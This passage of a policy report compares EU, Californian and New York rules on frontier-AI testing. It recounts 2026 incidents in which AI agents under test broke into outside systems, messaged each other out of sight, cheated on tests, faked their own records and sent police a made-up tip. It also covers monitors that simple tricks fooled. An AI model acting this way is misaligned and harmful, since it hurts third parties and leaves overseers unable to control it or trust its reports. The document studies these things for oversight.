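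A signatory that released a model after finding its risks unacceptable would break the Code. But the company sets the risk tiers and the safety margin, and decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, so two companies with identical test results could reach opposite decisions and both comply.

The company then writes a model report for the AI Office, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. The report includes all evaluation results that bear on the risks. It describes how staff ran and scored each test, how they drew out the model's abilities and, where possible, how the scores compare with human performance. It also includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any other transcripts that significantly affected the company's view of a risk.

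The samples let officials check the company's reading of its own results, but five transcripts are too few to reliably catch rare problems. If a model sabotages its task in 2% of transcripts and the company's graders miss it, five random transcripts have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.98^5) of including at least one case. Officials would need around 150 transcripts for a 95% chance. They may ask for more, but they would first need some reason to suspect a problem, and the company draws the sample.

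The company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on sale, and can redact it only on the basis of national security law. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it sends an interim version with its reasons for releasing the model. The interim version need not contain the evaluation results, so a model could be on the market for three weeks before any official saw them. The Code does not require the AI Office to approve a release, even when the report is on time.

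After release, the company updates the report when something undermines its reasoning, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with a few exceptions. If a planned change to a model would undermine that reasoning, the company must finish a new assessment and update the report before the changed version goes on sale. This partly addresses whether the tested version is the one in use. The public sees less than the AI Office does, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can leave out commercially sensitive details.

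### How good the tests must be

Under the European Commission's Code, tests also need internal validity, meaning the result is accurate for the test conditions, and external validity, meaning it is a fair guide to behaviour elsewhere. Other researchers should be able to reproduce the result. The Code says companies can show internal validity by using large enough samples, repeating runs under different conditions, reading transcripts closely and keeping test questions out of the training data. They might show external validity by documenting how the test environment differs from real use.

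The rules on elicitation address several reasons why tests underestimate a model's capabilities. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods that reduce the risk of missing an ability or of the model underperforming on purpose. They may, for example, have to vary the computing budget, improve the model's tools or train it further. At a minimum, they must match the skill of the people who would misuse the model in their scenarios, and the tools that customers are likely to give it. A company that considers only unskilled attackers therefore faces a lower minimum, although the general requirement of state-of-the-art elicitation should limit this effect.

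Staff need both technical skill and knowledge of the danger they are testing for. A PhD or equivalent experience, three years of relevant work, or having published a widely used test would indicate this expertise. Staff must also have enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and enough time to design, debug and analyse the tests. The Code's guideline of 20 business days applies to both the company's own testers and outside testers.

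Testers must also have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its chain of thought, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. The Code separately requires companies to test their safeguards, including under attack. A company that relies heavily on its safeguards to justify a release must test them more thoroughly. Its report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, so officials can see how much of the claimed safety comes from the safeguards.

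A signatory normally has to use independent outside evaluators as well as run its own tests, but it can skip the outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the older one on light benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and the company must know of no difference that would make it materially more dangerous. The older model may have been on the market before the chapter was published and never assessed under the Code. A new flagship would rarely qualify, but a smaller or cheaper version might, and its exemption would rest on the kind of quick test most likely to underrate a model.

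### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has much shorter provisions on testing. The act, which the state enacted on 29 September 2025 and AGORA archives as *California SB 53* (2025), applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Fine-tuning counts towards the total. The heavier duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

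The act concerns "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The list does not include large-scale political manipulation, which EU signatories must always assess. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with international rules up to June 2026, finds that such disagreements over definitions and scope have often blocked legislation.

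A large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and how it decides whether to release a model. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The act contains no rules on sample size, elicitation, testing time or staff qualifications. It makes the company's voluntary commitments legally binding by requiring it to follow its framework, but the company decides what those commitments are.

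A large developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include summaries of the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. An ordinary system card with this information is enough. The developer can redact trade secrets and material that affects security if it explains the redactions as far as it safely can and keeps the unredacted version for five years. It has no similar duty to keep the raw test logs.

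In California, a developer's framework must also cover risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets round the company's own oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The EU's Code requires no equivalent regular report for a model that never goes on sale. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release, and the Code's model report is due at release. California's officials may therefore receive information about internal use that the AI Office does not.

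The act also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger, to the Attorney General without retaliation. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) page lists the effective date as 1 January 2027.

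The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of California's, including the thresholds for computing power and revenue, the definition of catastrophic risk, the ten subjects a framework must cover and the summaries required at release. New York requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. This gives New York officials a slightly stronger basis for rejecting a vague framework.

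New York also has a dedicated regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and they share its running costs. They must send it summaries of internal-use assessments every three months unless it agrees to another schedule. The office can write rules and may consider further reporting and publication requirements, so it could ask for more test documentation without a new law. But the new article has no whistleblower protections like California's.

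Neither statute gives any state body the task of testing a model. In California, the Office of Emergency Services collects reports and reviews incidents, the Department of Technology recommends updates to the definitions, and the Attorney General brings lawsuits. The act also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research and innovation, but that part takes effect only if the legislature funds it. New York's office reads reports, makes rules and keeps a public list of developers. Neither statute entitles these officials to use a model before its release or to obtain a version without safeguards.

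Federal law could override both acts. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. Federal law does not seem to have overridden either act so far. The June 2026 executive order created voluntary testing, and pre-emption normally needs an act of Congress or regulations made under one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 10 November 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, treats SB 53 as a law that California is still putting into practice and federal policy as unsettled.

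### Who chooses, who sees and what a lie costs

| | EU, for a signatory of the Code | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the tests | The developer, with four compulsory risks and a quality standard | The developer, under its own framework | The developer, under its own framework |
| What officials receive about a release | All relevant results, with the methods | The public summary | The public summary |
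| Who outside sees raw results | The AI Office, through samples, with more on request | No state body as a matter of course | No state body as a matter of course |
| Internal use | Described in the report on a released model | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Confidential summary, normally every three months |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

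The EU figure comes from Article 101 of the AI Act, which covers both breaches of a provider's duties and misleading answers to a formal request for information. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. In California, a company with $20 billion in revenue would risk $1 million, or 0.005% of its revenue, for each false statement. The duties in both state acts add to those under other laws, so a lie could also have consequences under those laws, but the Californian penalty alone is tiny compared with the cost of delaying a major release.

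Both states prohibit "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Each prohibition covers every frontier developer, but the clauses that set the fines mention only large ones. In both states only the Attorney General can sue over a false statement, so the deterrent depends on that office finding out. A company that deletes a bad result before writing its summary has clearly broken the law, but the Attorney General would probably need an insider, a leak or an accident to discover it.

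### The case for letting developers test

California's approach goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which called for "trust but verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain the reasoning. Lawmakers who act early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Because the companies hold much of the expertise, the law lets them design their own risk management and requires them to disclose the evidence. Lawmakers can learn from that evidence what stricter rules would need to contain.

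A developer knows its own model and has access to every version of it, which is by itself a strong argument for self-assessment. Self-assessment is also safer in one respect, because the developer does not have to send the weights or a helpful-only version to another organisation, which might lose them.

Testing by the developer is also faster and cheaper for the state. A government team that spent the Code's 20 business days on each of the four compulsory risks in turn would need 16 weeks per model. Several teams could work in parallel, but the AI Office's evaluation unit is small and has other work. A developer pays for its own staff and computing power and can do much of the testing while training continues. State testing would either delay releases or require a much larger public body.

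Testing methods also change faster than laws. If a statute had fixed the smaller of the token budgets that AISI tried in its hacking tests, every developer would have had to report a time horizon that was far too low. The Code avoids this problem by requiring the "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. The European Commission also plans to review the Code at least every two years. However, the companies do much of the research, so they have a large say in what counts as the forefront.

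Some supporters of SB 53 want the law to stay light. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that generally favours light regulation, praises it in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* for leaving room to experiment while giving the state timely information. The foundation prefers SB 53 to SB 1047, the broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but says the law's value will depend on how California carries it out.

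### Dangers that nobody tested for

The main objection is that a regulator who only reads documents cannot see what the developer did not test. Suppose a company never tests whether its model could attack the control systems of a water plant. Its report could be honest, detailed and reassuring, and still omit the most serious danger. Penalties for lying would not apply, because nothing in the report would be false. They also would not apply to a company that sincerely and reasonably believed a weak test was good enough.

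EU officials have some protection against weak or incomplete testing by developers. Companies must cover four compulsory risks, which prevents the most obvious omissions, and the methods section of a report may reveal a small token budget or too few runs. Because the AI Office receives reports from several companies, it can also notice when one tested for something that another ignored. If it is not satisfied, it can demand more information and evaluate the model itself. However, a danger that every company missed would not appear in any report.

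State officials have much less information to work with. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the act has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group was campaigning against making SB 53 the national standard, but its description fits the text. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that the "trust but verify" approach gives government bodies the power to verify companies' claims. In SB 53 that power amounts to receiving documents and incident reports, protecting informants and going to court. These measures help catch a company that broke its promises but are much less useful for finding out whether the promises were adequate.

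SB 53's whistleblower protections cover the employees most likely to know that a test was poor, but only when they report a violation or a "specific and substantial danger". An employee who thinks the company should have tested for longer may have evidence of neither, unless the company's framework promised the longer test.

Holding developers to their own commitments also gives them a reason to promise little. A large developer that commits to 30,000 runs and does 10,000 has broken the law, while one that commits to "appropriate testing" and does 1,000 probably has not. Similarly, a company must send a summary of "any assessment" it makes of internal use, so one whose framework provides for few assessments has little to send. Publication limits this somewhat, because journalists and rivals can compare frameworks and companies must publicly justify each material change. New York's office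 could also use its rules to require more detail.

A year after the act passed, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how much detail frameworks should contain among the choices California still has to make, along with which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort incident reports. They also think the state must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and prepare for the possibility that AI takes over AI research. Several people who worked on the report have since taken related jobs, including one writer at Anthropic, one adviser at OpenAI and another writer at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' summaries.

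## How far developers' own reports held up in 2026

Officials can seldom check developers' documents against other evidence. Some comparison became possible in 2026, because AI agents under test got into other organisations' systems and those organisations had their own records. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing between July and October. About half of these reached an outside party. The executive's personal tally is more than 80 cases. All four developers are American, so their record is no guide to how Chinese developers behave.

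### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, dated 16 July 2026, announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure. Staff had detected the intrusion that week, largely with their own AI tools. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* noted that they had not identified the model behind it.

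The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was running them through a hacking test called ExploitGym with some safeguards off. OpenAI did not know they were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to agent activity inside the company's own network, and the next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, about a week after the attack ended.

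It had had earlier chances to notice. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August lists several:

- In late May an internal team saw agents that were supposed to work in isolation leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run need not stop.
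- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

The attack on Hugging Face followed within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. If those leaders had written a report for a regulator on 7 July, they could have left out the message board in good faith.

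OpenAI's first public account also needed correcting. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later it added that the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It had also initially written that the agents wanted to take the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database. The later investigations found that most of the agents had already obtained the answers by cheating and were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them. OpenAI had labelled its July findings preliminary, so the corrections are not evidence of bad faith. But a regulator who acted on the first version would have tried to protect the answers, which would have done little to address the agents' actual motive.

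### The Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not notice. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and its security staff had recorded it by 12 August. They told the agency on 10 September, in an email to an address for security tip-offs from the public.

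The agency's staff first saw the email the following afternoon. They took the portal offline on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office heard on 19 September. These dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament in November. So when OpenAI published its report on Hugging Face in August, its staff had known about a breach of a government system for at least two weeks, and the government concerned did not hear of it for another two weeks.

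When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, he complained about OpenAI's delay in reporting it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had failed to detect it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and that its response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, which was how Australia learned of it.

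Once the agency knew, it could check OpenAI's account independently. Its penetration testers confirmed the vulnerability, and its security team searched the portal's logs to see whether the agent had done only what the email described. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes how the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals-intelligence agency, joined a forensic investigation. A briefing for the minister on 18 September reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, which matched what OpenAI had written. An investigation like this is a much better check than reading a company's report, but a victim who has noticed nothing cannot start one until the developer gets in touch. By the October hearing OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

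### Anthropic and Google

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed transcripts of its own hacking tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. The earliest dated from April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). TechRadar attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner. The test machines had a live internet connection, but the models' instructions described an offline simulation.

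A smaller case came to light in October. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had used a public web form to send Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* explains that the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and buying things, but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police had never seen it because it had gone to spam. They called the delay "unacceptable" in a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Anthropic judged that this and its other incidents had minimal real-world impact.

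The accounts of Google's case are brief and second-hand. The Ukrainian site bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* reports that Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a hacking test in May. TechRadar's author writes that Google took roughly four months to confirm it. If that is right, Google's record is worse than the others', because when a company only confirms a breach, someone else must first learn enough to ask about it.

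Three of the cases have dates precise enough to compare:

| Case | Who noticed first | From the event to the developer's discovery | From discovery to telling the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim | 9 days | Same day |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | At most 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Philadelphia police | Anthropic | 72 days | 9 days |

The difference is what one would expect, though three cases are too few to establish a pattern. Hugging Face had already announced its break-in and was looking for the culprit. In the other two cases, the victim did not know about the incident, so nobody outside the company was pressing for an answer.

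### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to investigate how its agents had behaved. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses that METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

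The investigators had good evidence about what the agents did. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. This check mattered because on their first two visits they had worked with only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI supplied the larger set after the investigators pointed out that their data was incomplete. With it they could establish that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

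The investigators had to take OpenAI's word that nobody had edited the transcripts, that the company had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, and that nothing critical was missing from the days before that. They noticed no sign of editing, but they could not search OpenAI's systems. They also could not question the model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. Some agents had practised faking their own records, and over 7% of the transcripts contained at least one faked action. The fakes that the investigators found were small and obvious.

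Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents read most of them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators saw no evidence that it lied, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

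OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions.

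The agreed scope limited the investigation more than any of this. The scope covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It left out the earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. In July METR had argued for a much broader kind of investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted outsiders to trace such behaviour back to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes would work, which could take weeks or months.

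The outside report supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did, but it has almost no bearing on what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June or why they let the tests continue. The public has only the company's version of those matters. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its findings, but OpenAI chose those advisers.

### Cases in the developers' favour

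In September, internal tests also led OpenAI to shelve the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Reuters covered in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). No law required OpenAI to pass that test, and a release would have earned money, so the decision is strong evidence that a developer will sometimes act on an inconvenient result. It is weaker evidence of what a developer does without outside scrutiny, because it came two months after the Hugging Face break-in, when politicians and journalists were watching OpenAI closely.

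Much of the damaging information in this section also comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI published the dates on which its staff had missed warnings. Anthropic searched old transcripts and reported what it found, and it told the Philadelphia police about a tip that nobody had read. These admissions are probably true, because companies have little reason to invent facts that embarrass them. It is much harder to judge whether the admissions are complete, since a case that a company found and kept quiet about would not appear in the public record.

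Government testing would not rule out such accidents either, since AISI has reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its own hacking tests. The developer may be better placed to find them afterwards. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for misbehaviour. No regulator has those records, and few could afford to search them.

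### A figure that only Anthropic can check

Unlike the incidents, some of what developers report leaves no traces on other people's computers. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. A regulator would want to know whether those figures are right, because an AI system that does much of the work of building its successor could improve faster than anyone can test it.

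Outsiders cannot reproduce the number because it is based on records of Anthropic's internal work. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models rated whether Claude led each piece of work or only helped. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol is a reason for caution, although that was another company's model doing a different job. A model that tends to accept another agent's account of itself would probably give that agent too much credit. Anthropic's interests could bias the figure in either direction, since a high one may impress investors and a low one may reassure regulators.

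Checking the reported rise from under 1% to 26% would not be expensive. If outsiders drew 400 pieces of work at random and had people rate them without seeing Claude's verdicts, the sampling error on a figure of 26% would be about four percentage points in either direction, easily small enough to confirm or refute the rise. But Anthropic would have to give them access to its internal records.

### What counts as a control incident, and who must report one

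On 16 October the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), through its testing centre CAISSI, published guidance on incidents of this kind with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance's central term is "SI control incident". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that SI stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order tells federal agencies to write in place of "artificial intelligence".

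A control incident occurs when one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures for defining the agents' task or keeping humans in charge. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The National Law Review notes that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Under this definition, the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged in May could count even though no outsider was harmed.

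"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act as it did. An agent obeying instructions that a criminal hid in a web page is therefore not a control incident. TechRadar's author objects that this leaves out a danger that victims care about just as much. Anthropic's July cases may expose another gap. If a model attacked a real company because it was told to attack a target it believed was simulated, Anthropic could argue that the action was instructed.

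Some of the ten practices the agencies recommend address what went wrong in the summer. Before restarting agents after an incident, a developer should verify that its new controls would have caught the problem, for instance by replaying what the agents did. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after the 5 July discovery, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Investigators should have people verify the key facts and cross-check them with models from a different family, which METR and Redwood did not do when they used GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not its final target.

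The guidance is voluntary, though developers must still meet existing legal duties, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA. It encourages them to share control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA and, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, to tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. The National Law Review's contributors expect the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, which could give them some force in lawsuits and contracts. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. But it counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model only if it materially raises the risk of catastrophe, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify.

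NIST plans to revise its main guidance on incident response and to study what AI incident reports should contain, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and OpenAI told the October inquiry that it would welcome such a rule.

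## Outside auditors and evaluators between the developer and the state

The public learned much of what went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 because AI agents got into other people's computers. An independent body that examined developers regularly could look for problems before anyone was harmed. Lawmakers and companies have begun to call for such bodies, but they often use similar words for two different jobs.

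An external evaluator tests the model, while an auditor checks the company's practices and records. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, an evaluator could have measured how well OpenAI's agents hacked. Only an auditor could have found out that staff had looked into an alert on 27 June and let the test run continue.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding about one system can be misleading about the company as a whole. A developer has many models, including previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so an evaluator might show that the flagship is well controlled while nobody examines something riskier. A company might also guard its public interface well but store its weights carelessly, and anyone who stole them could run the model without filters. A compliance audit, in turn, can miss dangers in the model itself. A company that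 followed a weak safety framework to the letter would pass, and only tests would show that its model was dangerous.

### Rules that call for outsiders

A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test its model, in addition to running its own tests. The company appoints the evaluators and normally pays them. It must give them adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test runs without permission. It sends any reports they produce to the AI Office with its own model report, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and explains why it chose the evaluators.

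There are two exceptions. One covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The other applies when the company has searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code also covers the period after release. Signatories must give a sufficient number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and may not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. None of this binds a company that has not signed, which is probably why NPR describes outside evaluation in the EU as a recommendation. (The Commission can also appoint experts of its own under Article 92 of the AI Act, but they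 would work for the state.)

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. From 2028 they must also "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The developer hires the auditor, and presumably chooses and pays it. The audit covers compliance with the section of the act that requires the framework, so the auditor's main task is to check whether the company has followed the law and kept its own promises. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), by MINT, a research group that studies the ethics of AI, describes deep access to companies' non-public information as becoming a legal obligation, and mentions the Illinois law in that context.

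California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI developers' models. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The organisations would report aggregated results to the Attorney General and the legislature each year, so officials would learn more about the industry as a whole than about any one model. Developers could choose among the designated organisations, so the organisations might compete by being lenient, although the Attorney General could withdraw a designation. The 2025 version of another California bill, AB 1405, would require anyone carrying out an AI audit mandated by state law to enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct from the public. The bill would not guarantee auditors access to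 developers, but a register would help a state that requires audits, as Illinois now does, notice bad auditors.

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026) says the accord combines companies' own safety controls with internal and independent external reviews. Donald Trump called it morally binding, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the companies' boards would independently review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). On that description, each company hires the auditor whose report its board reviews.

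Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce a process for controls that keep models from entering other systems "in unexpected ways".
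- By 31 January 2027, minimum internal standards are to be in place, and an independent committee of the board is to meet to review compliance with the accord.

The companies agreed to hire an auditor, but the White House said only that they "will aim" to have the committee meet. If a company hires its auditor on the last permitted day, the auditor will have a month to produce something for the committee's first meeting. The dates don't determine what the auditor may see.

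### Evaluators with desks in the building

An embedded evaluator works inside the company, usually on its premises, with roughly the access of an employee who does similar work. The job combines testing and auditing. For example, the evaluator can attack a monitoring system and then ask the person who runs it why it has a gap.

METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 showed the value of this. Charnock and colleagues report that its evaluator found weaknesses in the system that monitors internal agents. Changing one setting could make an agent's traffic appear to come from another program. Because of a bug, helper agents started by another agent were not monitored. Simple tricks reliably fooled the monitor. But METR's account does not mention any test of what staff did once the monitor raised an alarm, which was the step that failed at OpenAI in June.

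Embedded evaluators could also observe a model during training. According to Charnock and colleagues, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 remarked on being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of its training. They also cite Apollo Research's warning that scheming can increase during training and then become hidden if the model learns to describe it innocently. An evaluator who receives the finished model would see only the last stage. In another of their examples, Anthropic's automated alignment tests found no severe misalignment in a model nicknamed Hacker-Opus, though it showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

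In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside review team with "ongoing access", desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk assessors. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed general support. OpenAI had already hosted METR and Redwood Research for six days after the July attack.

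In the middle of that month Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, which NPR calls the first embedded third-party evaluation partnership in the field. Accenture also has a business arrangement with Anthropic to encourage other companies to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. Accenture may do the evaluation work well, but a harsh report could damage a product that another part of the firm is helping to sell. The companies' press releases did not mention this possible conflict of interest. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's questions, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

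Charnock and colleagues point to precedents in other industries. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every power plant, and a federal banking regulator keeps staff on site at the largest banks. These precedents support keeping inspectors on site continuously. But those inspectors work for the state, and a plant cannot replace them with more lenient ones, whereas Anthropic itself chose Accenture.

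Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter and to keep editorial control over them. A senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, then to a government body if that failed. They accept that a permanent team could grow too close to the company, and suggest that colleagues who are not embedded periodically review its findings. Staff may also speak less freely around an evaluator, or move sensitive conversations to places the evaluator cannot see.

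### What the AI Office wants to know

The EU's AI Office is considering whether and how to use embedded evaluations. On 27 November 2026, the European Commission published a *Call for participants* inviting experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk. The call describes evaluators with employee-like access "over an extended period" and cites Charnock and colleagues' paper as an example.

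Its questions concern the points on which a developer and an evaluator are likeliest to disagree:

- Which internal models, training data, logs and incident records should evaluators see, and should they hear in advance about new training methods?
- Who settles a dispute if evaluators want to widen the scope of their work partway through?
- What may they publish, including about access the company refused?
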